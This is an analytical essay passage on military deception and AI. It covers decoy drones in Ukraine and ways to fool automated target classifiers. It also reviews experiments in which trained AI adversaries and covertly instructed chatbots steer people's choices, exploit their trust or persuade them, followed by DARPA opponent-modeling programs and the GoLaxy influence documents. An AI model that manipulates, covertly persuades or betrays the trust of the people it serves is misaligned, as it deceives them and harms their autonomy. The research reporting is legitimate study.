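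Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air missile between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. A crew that fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times what the decoy cost. The crew may know that four in ten of the drones are harmless, but if it can't tell which ones, it should still fire whenever 60 percent of the damage an armed drone would do exceeds the cost of the missile. For a $500,000 missile, that means damage above about $830,000, and damage to a power station would easily exceed that. The crew is like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who convicts despite knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

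Cheaper weapons change this calculation more than better intelligence does. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, so firing it makes sense if the damage would exceed about $4,200. Even two Stings cost less than a $10,000 decoy. Identifying decoys would still save interceptors, but firing at one by mistake is no longer so expensive.

Decoys also gather information, as the radio call at Kotlyne did. An expert quoted in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds* says Russia uses them in large numbers to locate Ukrainian fire teams, anti-aircraft missiles and radars. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports that some carry reconnaissance equipment that helps guide the main wave. A crew that recognizes a decoy therefore can't always ignore it, especially since some Gerberas carry explosives, according to Ihnat.

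It is harder to show that decoys help armed drones reach their targets. Anokhin counts hits from about 3 percent of launches in January and February 2025 and 17 percent in December, but he attributes the increase mostly to Russia choosing targets closer to the front, fitting antennas that resist jamming, and adding cameras that let operators steer around defenses. The largest attacks, which contain the most decoys, usually have the lowest hit rates. That does not prove that decoys fail, because large attacks often go deep into Ukraine and the drone hit rate does not count missiles that got through.

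By the spring of 2026 Ukraine was using interceptor drones in large numbers. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia responded with faster drones, launching about 350 jet-powered ones in June and 1,500 in July. In the week of 22 to 28 November, 1,126 of more than 1,900 drones were jets, according to *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (h.ua, 2026), so decoys made up at most slightly more than two-fifths of the total, and probably less. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones. Speed apparently got more drones through that week than imitation did, although decoys may have helped by keeping the crews busy.

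### When the target is a machine

A radar reflector deceives a sensor, but a person often still decides whether to fire. Software is now taking over more of that work. Maurin notes that drones near the front increasingly use object-detection programs to find targets and guide the last part of the flight. The US military's definition of a decoy, as quoted by the European army cooperation body Finabel (2025), already includes deceiving "enemy surveillance devices" or misleading "enemy evaluation".

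In an automated chain, a sensor turns a vehicle into a pattern of pixels, heat or radio signals. Detection software marks the parts that might be an object, and a classifier gives each one a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.92". Other software may compare the label with reports from a second sensor. Finally, a person or a program decides whether to attack. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* distinguishes physical decoys, which imitate how a target looks, from technical ones, which imitate its signals. A headquarters is visible and also emits signals, so a convincing fake needs tents and vehicles as well as radio traffic.

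A decoy tank only has to match the features the classifier uses. If the classifier learned from pictures of real tanks and empty fields, it may label a heated inflatable of the right shape as a tank, because shape and heat were enough to tell the training pictures apart.

This advantage may not last. Once the enemy has inspected some decoys, or noticed that they do not burn like tanks, it can add labeled pictures of decoys to the training data. Suppose that half of the objects with the right shape and heat are now decoys, and that the retrained classifier also looks for vehicle tracks on the ground. If tracks lead to 80 percent of real tanks but only 10 percent of decoys, an object with tracks has an 89 percent chance of being real, and one without tracks has an 18 percent chance.

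The side that makes the decoys can respond by driving a truck up to each one. If tracks then lead to 80 percent of the decoys too, they no longer help the classifier tell decoys from tanks, and its estimate returns to 50 percent. The decoy makers can also brush away the tracks behind their real tanks so that the software classifies them as decoys. Retraining removes one weakness but can create another, just as a commander who has learned to distrust radio traffic can be fooled by radio silence. The main difference between software and a commander is that an army can copy an improved classifier to thousands of drones, though every copy has the same remaining weaknesses.

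Retraining helps only where the sensor can measure a difference. Otherwise the enemy has to look more closely, and the resources this takes matter. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) analyzes this problem for fake passwords that reveal an intruder who uses them. The defender would like the intruder to be just barely willing to use a password he finds, but that is also when checking is most valuable to him. For example, suppose the intruder gains 1 from using a real password and loses 1 from using a fake one. If he thinks 90 percent are real, a perfect check raises his average gain only from 0.8 to 0.9, but if he thinks half are real, it raises it from 0 to 0.5.

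When checks are hard to make, decoys work as well as they would if no check existed. As checks become easier, the defender may have to use a smaller share of decoys among the passwords an intruder is willing to try, even if the intruder never checks. A small drone that can fly over and photograph a suspected tank from the side is an easy check. Gans also finds that easier checks can reduce the number of triggered decoys without reducing attacks on real passwords. By analogy, an army should not judge how well its decoys protect real vehicles only by the number of decoys the enemy destroys.

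Maurin wants armies to plan deception against the whole automated chain, including how fast it reaches decisions. He has a commercial interest in this, because he founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys that imitate tactical signals. At Kotlyne he saw people react to a fake call, but he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He thinks a decoy might produce a false picture, or might only use up analysts' attention or computing capacity before the enemy rejects it. He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to label a known fake signature.

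Other field reports have the same gap. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a dummy weapon that Russian troops had left visible near better-hidden real equipment. In another case, they had disguised a damaged tank as the one that had just fired, while the working tank stood in a shelter nearby. Both tricks exploit a human habit. After Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the source and may stop at the first plausible weapon. The Ukrainian 42nd Brigade could describe these decoys because it had seen through them, whereas successful decoys are less likely to appear in such reports.

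Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, reports on mannequins in trenches and raises the possibility that AI systems could mistake them for soldiers, but documents no case of this. UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* credits Ukrainian decoys with making Russia waste munitions. A wasted munition doesn't show whether the software or the operator made the mistake. To find out, an army would need records of how its classifier labeled decoys and real vehicles, before and after retraining, and what the operator then decided.

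People and machines check their information differently. The Russians who heard Maurin's call sent two men to look. A drone that chooses its own target in the last seconds of flight cannot send anyone to check. If it is wrong, it wastes one munition, but an automated warning system in a nuclear crisis could make a far more serious mistake.

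## Experiments in which AI steers human choices

Researchers have studied machines that choose what to show a person in order to get a particular decision. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs they call adversaries to do this in three simple games. The adversaries got people to favor one of two equally rewarding options, make more mistakes in a test of attention, and invest money that the program then kept.

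In these experiments, the researchers wrote the goal into the program, and they knew how people behaved, or would be expected to behave, without steering. In the historical cases, it was often unclear which decision the controller wanted.

### Training an adversary on a model of people

The researchers start by building an opponent model. They record people playing a game that nobody is manipulating, then fit a recurrent neural network to the records. Such a network keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers that summarizes the game so far. After each move it updates this state from the player's last choice, the reward that followed and what is now on the screen. It then gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training makes the following quantity, added up over all players and moves, as small as possible:

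loss = −log(probability the network gave to the choice the player actually made)

A choice that the network gave a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1 to the total, while one it gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. The researcher does not have to specify in advance how people learn. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had already used this approach on patients with depression and healthy volunteers in *Models that learn how humans learn*. The networks are tiny, and the largest had ten units, according to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

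Next, the adversary trains on this network, which stays fixed during this stage. It learns by reinforcement, trying different moves and gradually favoring those that earn more points. Its moves are the rewards or symbols it gives the simulated player, and it earns points when that player does what the researchers want. In principle it could train on people, but it needs hundreds of thousands of training steps, and people are too slow for that.

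Finally, the researchers test the adversary on new people. The network now takes in each choice the person makes, rather than making its own, and updates its internal state. The adversary uses that state to decide what the person sees next. Two of the three games used this closed-loop steering. For the other, a test of attention, the researchers trained an open-loop adversary that received no information about the person's responses.

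### Twenty-five rewards on each side

In the first game, people chose 100 times between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. A smiling face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. The task comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which used it to launch a competition between psychological principles and quantitative models as ways of influencing choice.

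Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would give a reward if picked. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it could not favor the target square by giving it more. A person who clicked at random would find 12 or 13 rewards on each square and have no reason to prefer either. The researchers fitted their network to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who picked the target square 70 percent of the time.

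The adversary achieved this by placing rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, which used up the required 25 without the person noticing. Suppose the person has a 10 percent chance of choosing the other square whenever it holds a reward, and an 80 percent chance of choosing the target square whenever it holds one. On average, the person will find 2.5 of the 25 rewards on the other square and 20 of the 25 on the target square, so the target square will seem clearly better to the person.

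Simulated games show more of the adversary's tactics. In one, it began by rewarding the target square often and then did so less often, which saved rewards for later and barely changed the simulated player's preference. When the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often again. Another simulated player tended to try the unwanted square, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary placed a reward on the unwanted square for the next move, when the player had just left it.

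Every face on the screen accurately showed the result of the choice the player had just made. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the adversary influenced only which facts came to light. Unlike the judge, the players did not know that a program was timing the rewards to influence them. They also saw only the result of the square they picked. If the screen had also shown the other square's result, the adversary could not have hidden any rewards, and the players could have counted 25 on each side.

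### When the model does not fit the target

The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value and usually picks the better one. They then swapped the two adversaries. The table shows the share of simulated choices that went to the target square.

| Adversary trained on | Tested on a model of Q-learning | Tested on a model of people |
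|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.8 percent | 58.1 percent |
| People | 55.2 percent | 76.4 percent |

Without steering, the figure would be 50 percent. Using the wrong adversary therefore removed about 70 percent of the effect on the model of people and nearly 80 percent on the model of Q-learning. The supplement shows that both swapped tests used fitted networks, so the 58 percent is a prediction about people, not a measurement.

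The result supports Leonenko and Thomas's point about filters, that a controller has to know the particular subject it is trying to steer. The two adversaries had the same budget of rewards and learned in the same way, but developed different tactics. Against Q-learning, the adversary gave a few target rewards in the first half of the game and held back the unwanted ones until late. Against people, it began with a dense run of target rewards and hid the others throughout.

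Even the right adversary did less well with real people than in simulation, at 70 percent compared with 76. The researchers suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the training data. They also describe a more general problem called extrapolation error. The network learns from games that nobody is manipulating, but a successful adversary leads people into situations that rarely occur in those games, where the network's predictions may be poor.

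Larger models of human choice now exist, but size alone may not solve this problem. *Centaur* (2024) presents a large model trained on records of psychological experiments. One group of experiments in its data contains 160,200 choices by 534 people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested the model as a stand-in for human participants. In a game where the better of two options occasionally changes, some of the model's simulated players seemed to switch at random instead of following the rewards.

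The same paper shows why a model can predict people well without behaving like them. A rule that predicts the player will repeat the last choice is often right, because people often repeat themselves. But a simulated player that follows this rule mostly keeps pressing the same button, whatever reward it gets. An adversary trains on the choices the model generates when it runs on its own, so accurate prediction does not guarantee that the adversary will learn anything useful about people.

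### Causing mistakes and building trust

In the second game, people saw 350 symbols one after another. They had to press the space bar for a common symbol, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The adversary could change the order of the symbols but not the share that required a press, which was fixed at 90 percent. People made 9.5 errors on average when the order was random, while a separate group of 139 people averaged 11.7 when the adversary chose the order.

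The adversary put more of the rare symbols toward the end, when people in the training data had been more likely to press by mistake. It put some earlier, probably because people would have stayed alert if the rare symbols had all come in a short burst. An increase of about two errors in 350 responses is small, but the adversary's plan was fixed and it could manipulate almost nothing. The experiment is not a good example of reflexive control, though, because a person who presses the bar by mistake has not reasoned toward a decision.

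The third game, about trust, is much closer to what Lefebvre had in mind. A human investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee then chooses how much to return. If the investor sends 10 units and the trustee returns a third of the resulting 30, both end the round with 20. If the trustee returns less than a third, the investor would have done better to send nothing.

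The adversary played the trustee and tried to earn as much as possible. In early rounds, it returned up to 75 percent to investors who had sent very little. An investor who sends 4 units then gets 9 back, which costs the adversary little and gives the investor a good reason to send more. If the investor later sends all 20, the trustee receives 60 and can keep them. The adversary later cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Over the whole game, it earned significantly more than a trustee that made random repayments. Language models playing national leaders in simulated nuclear crises have also built trust and then broken it.

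Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap. It also began with generous repayments, but later returned amounts in proportion to what the investor sent. A controller could use the same method to encourage cooperation. But early generosity from either adversary looks much the same to the investor.

### A simple rule does as well

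Steering people's choices may not require an adversary trained by machine learning. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a hand-written rule that the researchers entered in Dan and Loewenstein's competition. It relies on the idea that people like regular patterns. At first, every second click on the target square earns a reward, then every third, then every fourth, and so on. If the person tries the other square, the pattern stops, and it resumes only when the person commits to the target again. The rule hides most of the other square's rewards the same way the adversary does.

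With the same 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side, people picked the target 69.8 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent under the adversary. The comparison is not exact because the two results come from separate groups of people. Still, a method based on a general fact about people steered choices about as well as a network fitted to data from 484 people.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by the competition's organizers, concludes instead that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behavior in their task. Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math* reports that a model called CATIE did better than both Q-learning and psychological strategies. The two conclusions probably concern different parts of the competition. In one part, entrants had to fix the order of rewards in advance, and in the other they could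 respond to each choice. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues won the second part, and their rule also beat the best fixed schedule by several percentage points. If CATIE won in the first part, a good model matters most to a controller who cannot watch the target. A controller who can watch may do well with a rough rule and frequent corrections.

In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, George, Iyer and colleagues look for the parts of behavior that an adversary changes. They model people's behavior with a network of only four units, which is small enough to inspect, and look for its fixed points. A fixed point is the preference at which the modeled player settles if the same event keeps happening, such as choosing a certain square and winning nothing.

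In the choice game, only the fixed points for unrewarded choices changed significantly. One moved from −0.24 to 1.11 in log-odds, or from a probability of about 44 percent to about 75 percent. People's responses to rewards did not change significantly. This pattern fits the tactic of giving fewer rewards once a person has settled on the target, which works only if the person tolerates unrewarded choices. According to one abstract of the paper, adversaries reshape the "entire attractor landscape", but the results support the narrower description.

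George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point before any manipulation predicts how far the adversary will move it, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36 percent of people who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. This pattern may be partly arithmetic. If an adversary pushes everyone toward roughly the same preference, each extra unit of starting distance adds about one unit of movement, which gives a slope near −1. The reported slope is −0.86.

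Based on this work, they propose an audit in which a company or regulator would fit the small network to users' records and look for fixed points that had drifted outside the normal range. A military staff could in principle check its own responses to warnings in the same way. However, the audit would not identify the cause of a drift. Israeli officers who paid less attention to Egyptian exercises each year would have shown a drift even if Egypt had held the exercises only for training.

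### Hidden arguments and open ones

People in these games learned from rewards. A chatbot can also give reasons in words, which is closer to how most leaders receive information. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI. Chatbots with a hidden manipulative aim shifted participants' choices. A simple instruction to manipulate could work as well as giving the chatbot established psychological techniques.

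In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that people could use for whatever they liked. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of the groups with an ordinary chatbot had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

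Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The effect was just large enough to detect on a more sensitive three-question scale. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that the users chose the topics. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-argument group had heard anything about basic income from their chatbot. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40 percent still never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Rarity can't be the only reason, because people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet their views shifted no more. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median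 of 54 words per conversation that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

The timing of the measurements also favors the open conversation, because the researchers asked for people's views immediately after it but weeks after some of the hidden arguments. Among people who had an opening for a hidden argument in the 24 hours before they were asked, the hidden arguments' effect was about three times its average, but still less than a third of the open conversation's.

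Hiding the argument did not conceal the persuasion especially well. People in the hidden-argument group were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. People in the open conversation noticed the persuasion far more clearly but were still swayed. Although Thomas emphasizes secrecy, in this experiment the chatbot was more persuasive when it argued openly and had enough time to make its case than when it disguised its argument. However, the chatbot was not an enemy, and people had little to lose by agreeing with it.

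Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants discussed British policy questions or a charity by text without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate from a £1 bonus.

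AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were poor at telling them apart.

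Among the people whom the researchers could reach again five to ten months later, AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. A controller in a crisis may need changed opinions to last only a few hours, not until election day as a political campaign does. The 12.9-point figure would therefore be more relevant to the controller, although it may not apply to commanders.

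The controller may not need a detailed profile of each target, either. Argyle (2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion and found no evidence that tailored messages or interactive conversations were much more persuasive than one generic message. The swapped adversaries in the choice game had trained on the wrong kind of learner altogether, so their failure does not contradict this finding. The controller there needed a model of how people in general learn. The rule based on regular patterns also used no prior information about the individual and adjusted only to what the person did.

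### What carries over to a commander

Dezfouli, who worked at the Australian science agency CSIRO, called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering" (CSIRO, 2021). Whether they extend to war depends on how a commander's situation differs from a game on a screen.

The most important difference is that the controller does not own all of the inputs. In the choice game, the adversary set every reward, and the players had no other source of information. A commander also has satellites, prisoners, allies and his own patrols. One more source can matter a great deal. In the earlier example, fake radio traffic sent the target north by raising its estimate of a northern attack to 67 percent. Suppose that the target also has aerial photographs of the north, which would show many tanks before 80 percent of northern attacks but only 20 percent of southern ones. They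 show few:

P(north given traffic and few tanks) = (0.67 × 0.2) / (0.67 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

The target stays in the south. The controller now needs decoy tanks as well as transmitters, and both must support the same deception. AI might help keep the deception consistent, but none of these experiments tested that.

Other information does not protect a commander from being steered if he cannot see what would have happened had he decided differently. The players who saw only the square they picked had the same problem, as did Israel after the alarm in the spring of 1973.

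Higher stakes could make a target either harder or easier to steer. Players in the choice game had little reason to study the evidence closely. In the version with regular patterns, people who divided their choices almost evenly found 28 rewards and everyone else found about 25, so being steered cost them roughly three cents. A commander whose army is at risk will study the evidence more carefully, but he also risks more by trying the other option. A player could test the second square for less than a cent, whereas a government that tests its suspicions by mobilizing spends a great deal and may alarm its opponent.

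The experiments tested people individually, but commanders have advisers. Advisers help if they see different evidence. If they all depend on the same manipulated reports, a vote among them can make the manipulation more likely to succeed. Suppose each of three advisers independently has a 70 percent chance of favoring the option the controller wants. A majority will favor it 78 percent of the time. Requiring all three to agree would reduce this to 34 percent but would also block many sound decisions. How the staff is organized also matters, as it did in October 1973, when the government did not hear the view of most senior Israeli analysts.

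Suspicion creates a technical problem for the controller as well as a psychological one. A network trained on people who suspect nothing has no examples of how suspicious people behave. A commander who expects tricks may switch options for no visible reason or do the opposite of what the evidence suggests, as Cao Cao did. The controller would then have to extrapolate, and its model of the commander is least reliable when it does. The persuasion experiments do not settle how much suspicion helps the target, because their participants were arguing with a stranger or a chatbot, not with someone trying to defeat them.

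The hidden-argument experiment has the most direct military parallel. If a staff used a chatbot for its daily work and an enemy changed the chatbot's instructions, the enemy would be in much the same position as Velez and colleagues. The small effect they found is somewhat reassuring, but the relevant topic rarely came up in their experiment, whereas a staff in a crisis would ask about the enemy constantly. The staff would also be asking for advice on a decision, as in Sabour's trial, not just chatting about money or work. However, a staff can check a chatbot's claims, and one discovered falsehood might end its influence.

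The choice game most closely resembles routine decisions at low levels of command. An air defense crew in Ukraine decides many times a week whether to fire, and it soon learns whether it has hit a decoy. An enemy that can see when the crew fires could adjust the next wave of drones. The enemy would have the same repetition and quick feedback as the adversary in the game, but it would not control everything the crew sees.

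A decision about whether to go to war offers neither, and it provides very little data. The adversary's opponent model was trained on 48,400 decisions, 100 from each of 484 people, and no head of government has made even a hundred decisions about war. A controller would have to train on other people, such as officers in war games. Officers resemble their leaders more than Q-learning resembles people, but nobody has measured how much of the steering effect would remain if a controller trained on officers were used on leaders.

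## Government programs that model an opponent's decisions

The US military has tested software against experienced officers in war games for about twenty years. Its research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), ran most of the programs described here. The programs first modeled brigades and small infantry teams, and later governments.

### CADET's rule-based enemy

CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, was a planning program for US Army brigades. A commander supplied a sketch of an operation with 2 to 20 large tasks. CADET ran on a laptop and took about 20 seconds to expand the sketch into up to 500 detailed actions with routes, times and supplies. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) explains how the program represented the enemy.

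The staff could enter the enemy's likely actions by hand. CADET added others using rules that experts had written in advance, each linking an action to a reaction and a counteraction. For example, when one unit passes through another's lines to attack, enemy artillery can hit it. CADET therefore searched for enemy guns within range and planned a response on the assumption that they would fire. It did not compare different moves the enemy might make or model enemy beliefs that someone could change.

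Nine Army and Marine officers graded plans for five brigade attacks without knowing which ones came from CADET. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical current quality, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and those of human staffs 4.4. The difference was not statistically significant, as the standard deviation was about 2. A human staff needed about 16 person-hours for each plan, and a user with CADET needed 0.4.

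CADET planned backward from key events that the human commander had already chosen, so its preparations appeared early in the schedule. This made the plans seem to the judges to anticipate the enemy several moves ahead, which Kott and Ownby call "largely an illusion". CADET also could not reason about deception. The judges graded written plans that no enemy ever fought against, so the scores show that CADET could write like a staff officer, but not that it could predict an opponent.

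Speed is still the clearest advantage of such tools. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH 2, machines made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times more options than teams of people alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. But Breaking Defense (2026) reports that none of six AI tools in an Air Force planning experiment was ready for operational use. The tools generated courses of action, which is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

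### RAID in a simulated city

DARPA started RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) in the fall of 2004. Unlike CADET, it was supposed to look ahead and detect deception. DARPA limited it to infantry fighting insurgents in a city.

One component of RAID estimated each insurgent team's emotions and goals from the team's behavior so far, then simulated many possible futures for it. Another treated the battle as a game and searched for good moves for both sides. A separate deception module looked for insurgent feints, partly by weighing what the insurgents would lose by attempting one against what they would gain if it worked.

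*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005. Experienced war gamers controlled 20 insurgent teams against a commander with 18 infantry teams and five armored vehicles. The same commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with a staff of four experts and once with RAID. The organizers did not tell the insurgent players whether the commander was using the staff or RAID, and the players could not guess.

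The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, the average was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81 percent, below the customary 95. A fair coin would come up heads at least 11 times in 18 tosses about 24 percent of the time. The results therefore suggest that one officer with RAID did about as well as one with four assistants, which was DARPA's goal, but not that he did better.

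These scores also reflect RAID's advice as well as its predictions, because commanders had to follow, in general outline, the moves it recommended for their own troops. Afterward, the commanders credited both its predictions and its advice on timing.

The experiments also compared how well RAID and the staff predicted enemy positions up to 30 minutes ahead. The staff's errors were on average twice as large as RAID's. However, both sides could see every unit on the map, so only intentions were hidden. The insurgents attempted nine feints, of which RAID caught four and the staff three. Both missed most of the feints, and nine is too few to show a difference between them.

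Some insurgent teams had orders to act out an emotion, and RAID generally identified the demoralized ones 10 to 15 minutes before the staff did. In one battle it labeled a team on the commander's flank "cowardly". He left the flank as it was and kept advancing, and the team never attacked. But an insurgent leader who knew how RAID assigned that label could have told a team to hang back until the commander had passed, then attack. RAID would have become part of the commander's filter, giving him a reason to expose his flank.

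In later experiments, each side initially knew about only 20 to 25 percent of the opposing force. Kott (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, scores an estimate by drawing a circle around each position where RAID or the staff thought insurgents were, then widening the circles until they contain half of the real positions, so a smaller radius is better. Sixty percent of RAID's estimates had a radius of 76 meters or less, while 60 percent of the staff's had a radius of 115 meters or less. About 34 percent of RAID's estimates were within 50 meters, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the staff's. RAID's advantage is much clearer here than in the 2005 battle scores, although it concerns where fighters were hiding and not what they would decide.

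Kott compares RAID with a human staff because the accuracy of any estimate depends on how cunning the enemy is. The comparison corrects for this if a given trick misleads the software and the staff by roughly the same amount. That assumption was reasonable in the experiments because the insurgent players did not know whether they were trying to fool the software or the staff. An enemy who had studied RAID could design tricks that fooled it but not people. Kott warns that an enemy can lead such software to wrong conclusions that are "at least partially predictable to the Red force" (the enemy). Leonenko had made a similar point about computers in 1995.

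The Army later tried RAID in exercises with real soldiers at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, where a company commander used it from his vehicle. As of 2007, the Army planned to build the technology into an experimental version of its intelligence system. Kott mentions no use in combat.

### From infantry teams to governments

DARPA's next programs dealt with larger opponents. *Making Gray-Zone Activity More Black and White* (2018) announced COMPASS, a program for understanding rivals who act against the United States without openly going to war. Another program, SCEPTER, aimed to generate strategies for whole campaigns. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Charles River Analytics to develop machine-generated battle planning* reports a $9.9 million contract for it.

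In December 2024 DARPA published a short notice called *Theory of Mind*, the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what someone else believes and wants. DARPA wanted to help national security officials find better ways of "deterring or incentivizing actions by adversaries" while "preventing unwanted escalation". It had renamed the project Kallisti by the following January, when it issued the *Kallisti Proposers Day Announcement* (2025).

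DARPA issued the solicitation, *Kallisti* (2025), on 6 February. It asked for models of what an adversary believes about the situation, how it weighs risks and rewards, and what strategies it uses to reach the outcome it wants. In Bayesian terms, these are the adversary's probabilities, its payoffs and its rule for choosing an action. The KGB's computer model had none of these because it measured national power. An official could use a model with all three to calculate the adversary's likely reply to a proposed American move. DARPA planned for people and algorithms to explore many such moves together in simulation.

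Kallisti was to last 30 months, in stages of 12, 6 and 12 months. Contractors had to meet the targets of one stage before starting the next.

The first version of the solicitation said this work would enable "deterrence and compellence", and the trade report *Wanted* (Keller, 2025) repeated the phrase. DARPA kept the phrase in its 25 February version but dropped it from the version posted the next day, without giving a reason. Since the rest of the description stayed the same, the deletion is weak evidence that the program changed.

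Deterrence and compellence depend on threats the opponent knows about, so these stated aims are not reflexive control. In the press, The Sociable's *An algorithmic Apple of Discord* calls Kallisti's predecessor a program to "predict and manipulate" adversaries, and International Man's *DARPA's Theory of Mind Warfare* describes "avatars" of enemy decision makers built from intercepted communications and social media. Neither manipulation nor avatars appear in DARPA's public notices.

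The suspicion has some basis, however. A president who could use a model to predict which threat would work could probably also use it to predict which false report would work, because both depend on how the adversary turns beliefs into decisions. DARPA also kept some details in an addendum that companies had to request, so the public description is incomplete.

Proposals were due on 4 April 2025. As of December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have announced a contractor or a result. If work began in the second half of 2025, the 30 months would end in 2028.

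A few related projects are public. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, a summary of the 2026 defense budget, lists "theory of mind for agent behavior modeling" among DARPA's projects but does not name Kallisti. In April 2026, the company CoVar (2026) announced a DARPA award to study how a decision maker's individual characteristics affect behavior. The announcement gives the purpose as improving decisions, delegation and trust, and does not mention enemies. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) acknowledges funding from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, but the contract number dates from 2023, before Kallisti existed.

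### What the GoLaxy documents show

Chinese military writers use the term "cognitive domain operations" for efforts to influence how an opponent perceives a situation and makes decisions. The most detailed evidence of a Chinese system for doing something like this comes from 399 pages of internal documents from a company called GoLaxy, which researchers at Vanderbilt University publicized in August 2025. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, describe GoLaxy as a Beijing firm that "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and military institutions. According to Defense One (2025), a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, but there is no public confirmation that the government controls it directly.

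According to Benson and Goldstein, GoLaxy collects social media data, profiles particular users, and then engages them through AI personas that adapt to each one. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that in the documents the company calls its main product the "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System".

The evidence is strongest for the data collection. An essay by the Vanderbilt researchers in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) says GoLaxy had profiles of more than 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people, and maps of Taiwan's government institutions that recorded their political tendencies, attitude toward China and GPS coordinates. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy also had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and over 2,000 other American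 political figures and opinion leaders. The Record says the 117 were all Republicans, which neither Axios nor the essay mentions.

How GoLaxy has used these profiles is less certain. The researchers say it has run influence campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but GoLaxy denies providing technical support for activities in either place. The essay found that GoLaxy's active deployments appeared confined to the Indo-Pacific. It treated operations in the United States only as a possibility, so the American profiles are evidence of preparation or curiosity, but not of a campaign.

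Axios could not verify the documents when the story broke. Goldstein and Benson have since released them, and the Taiwanese research organization Doublethink Lab has analyzed them. Even if the documents are all authentic, the company had reason to exaggerate in describing its own product.

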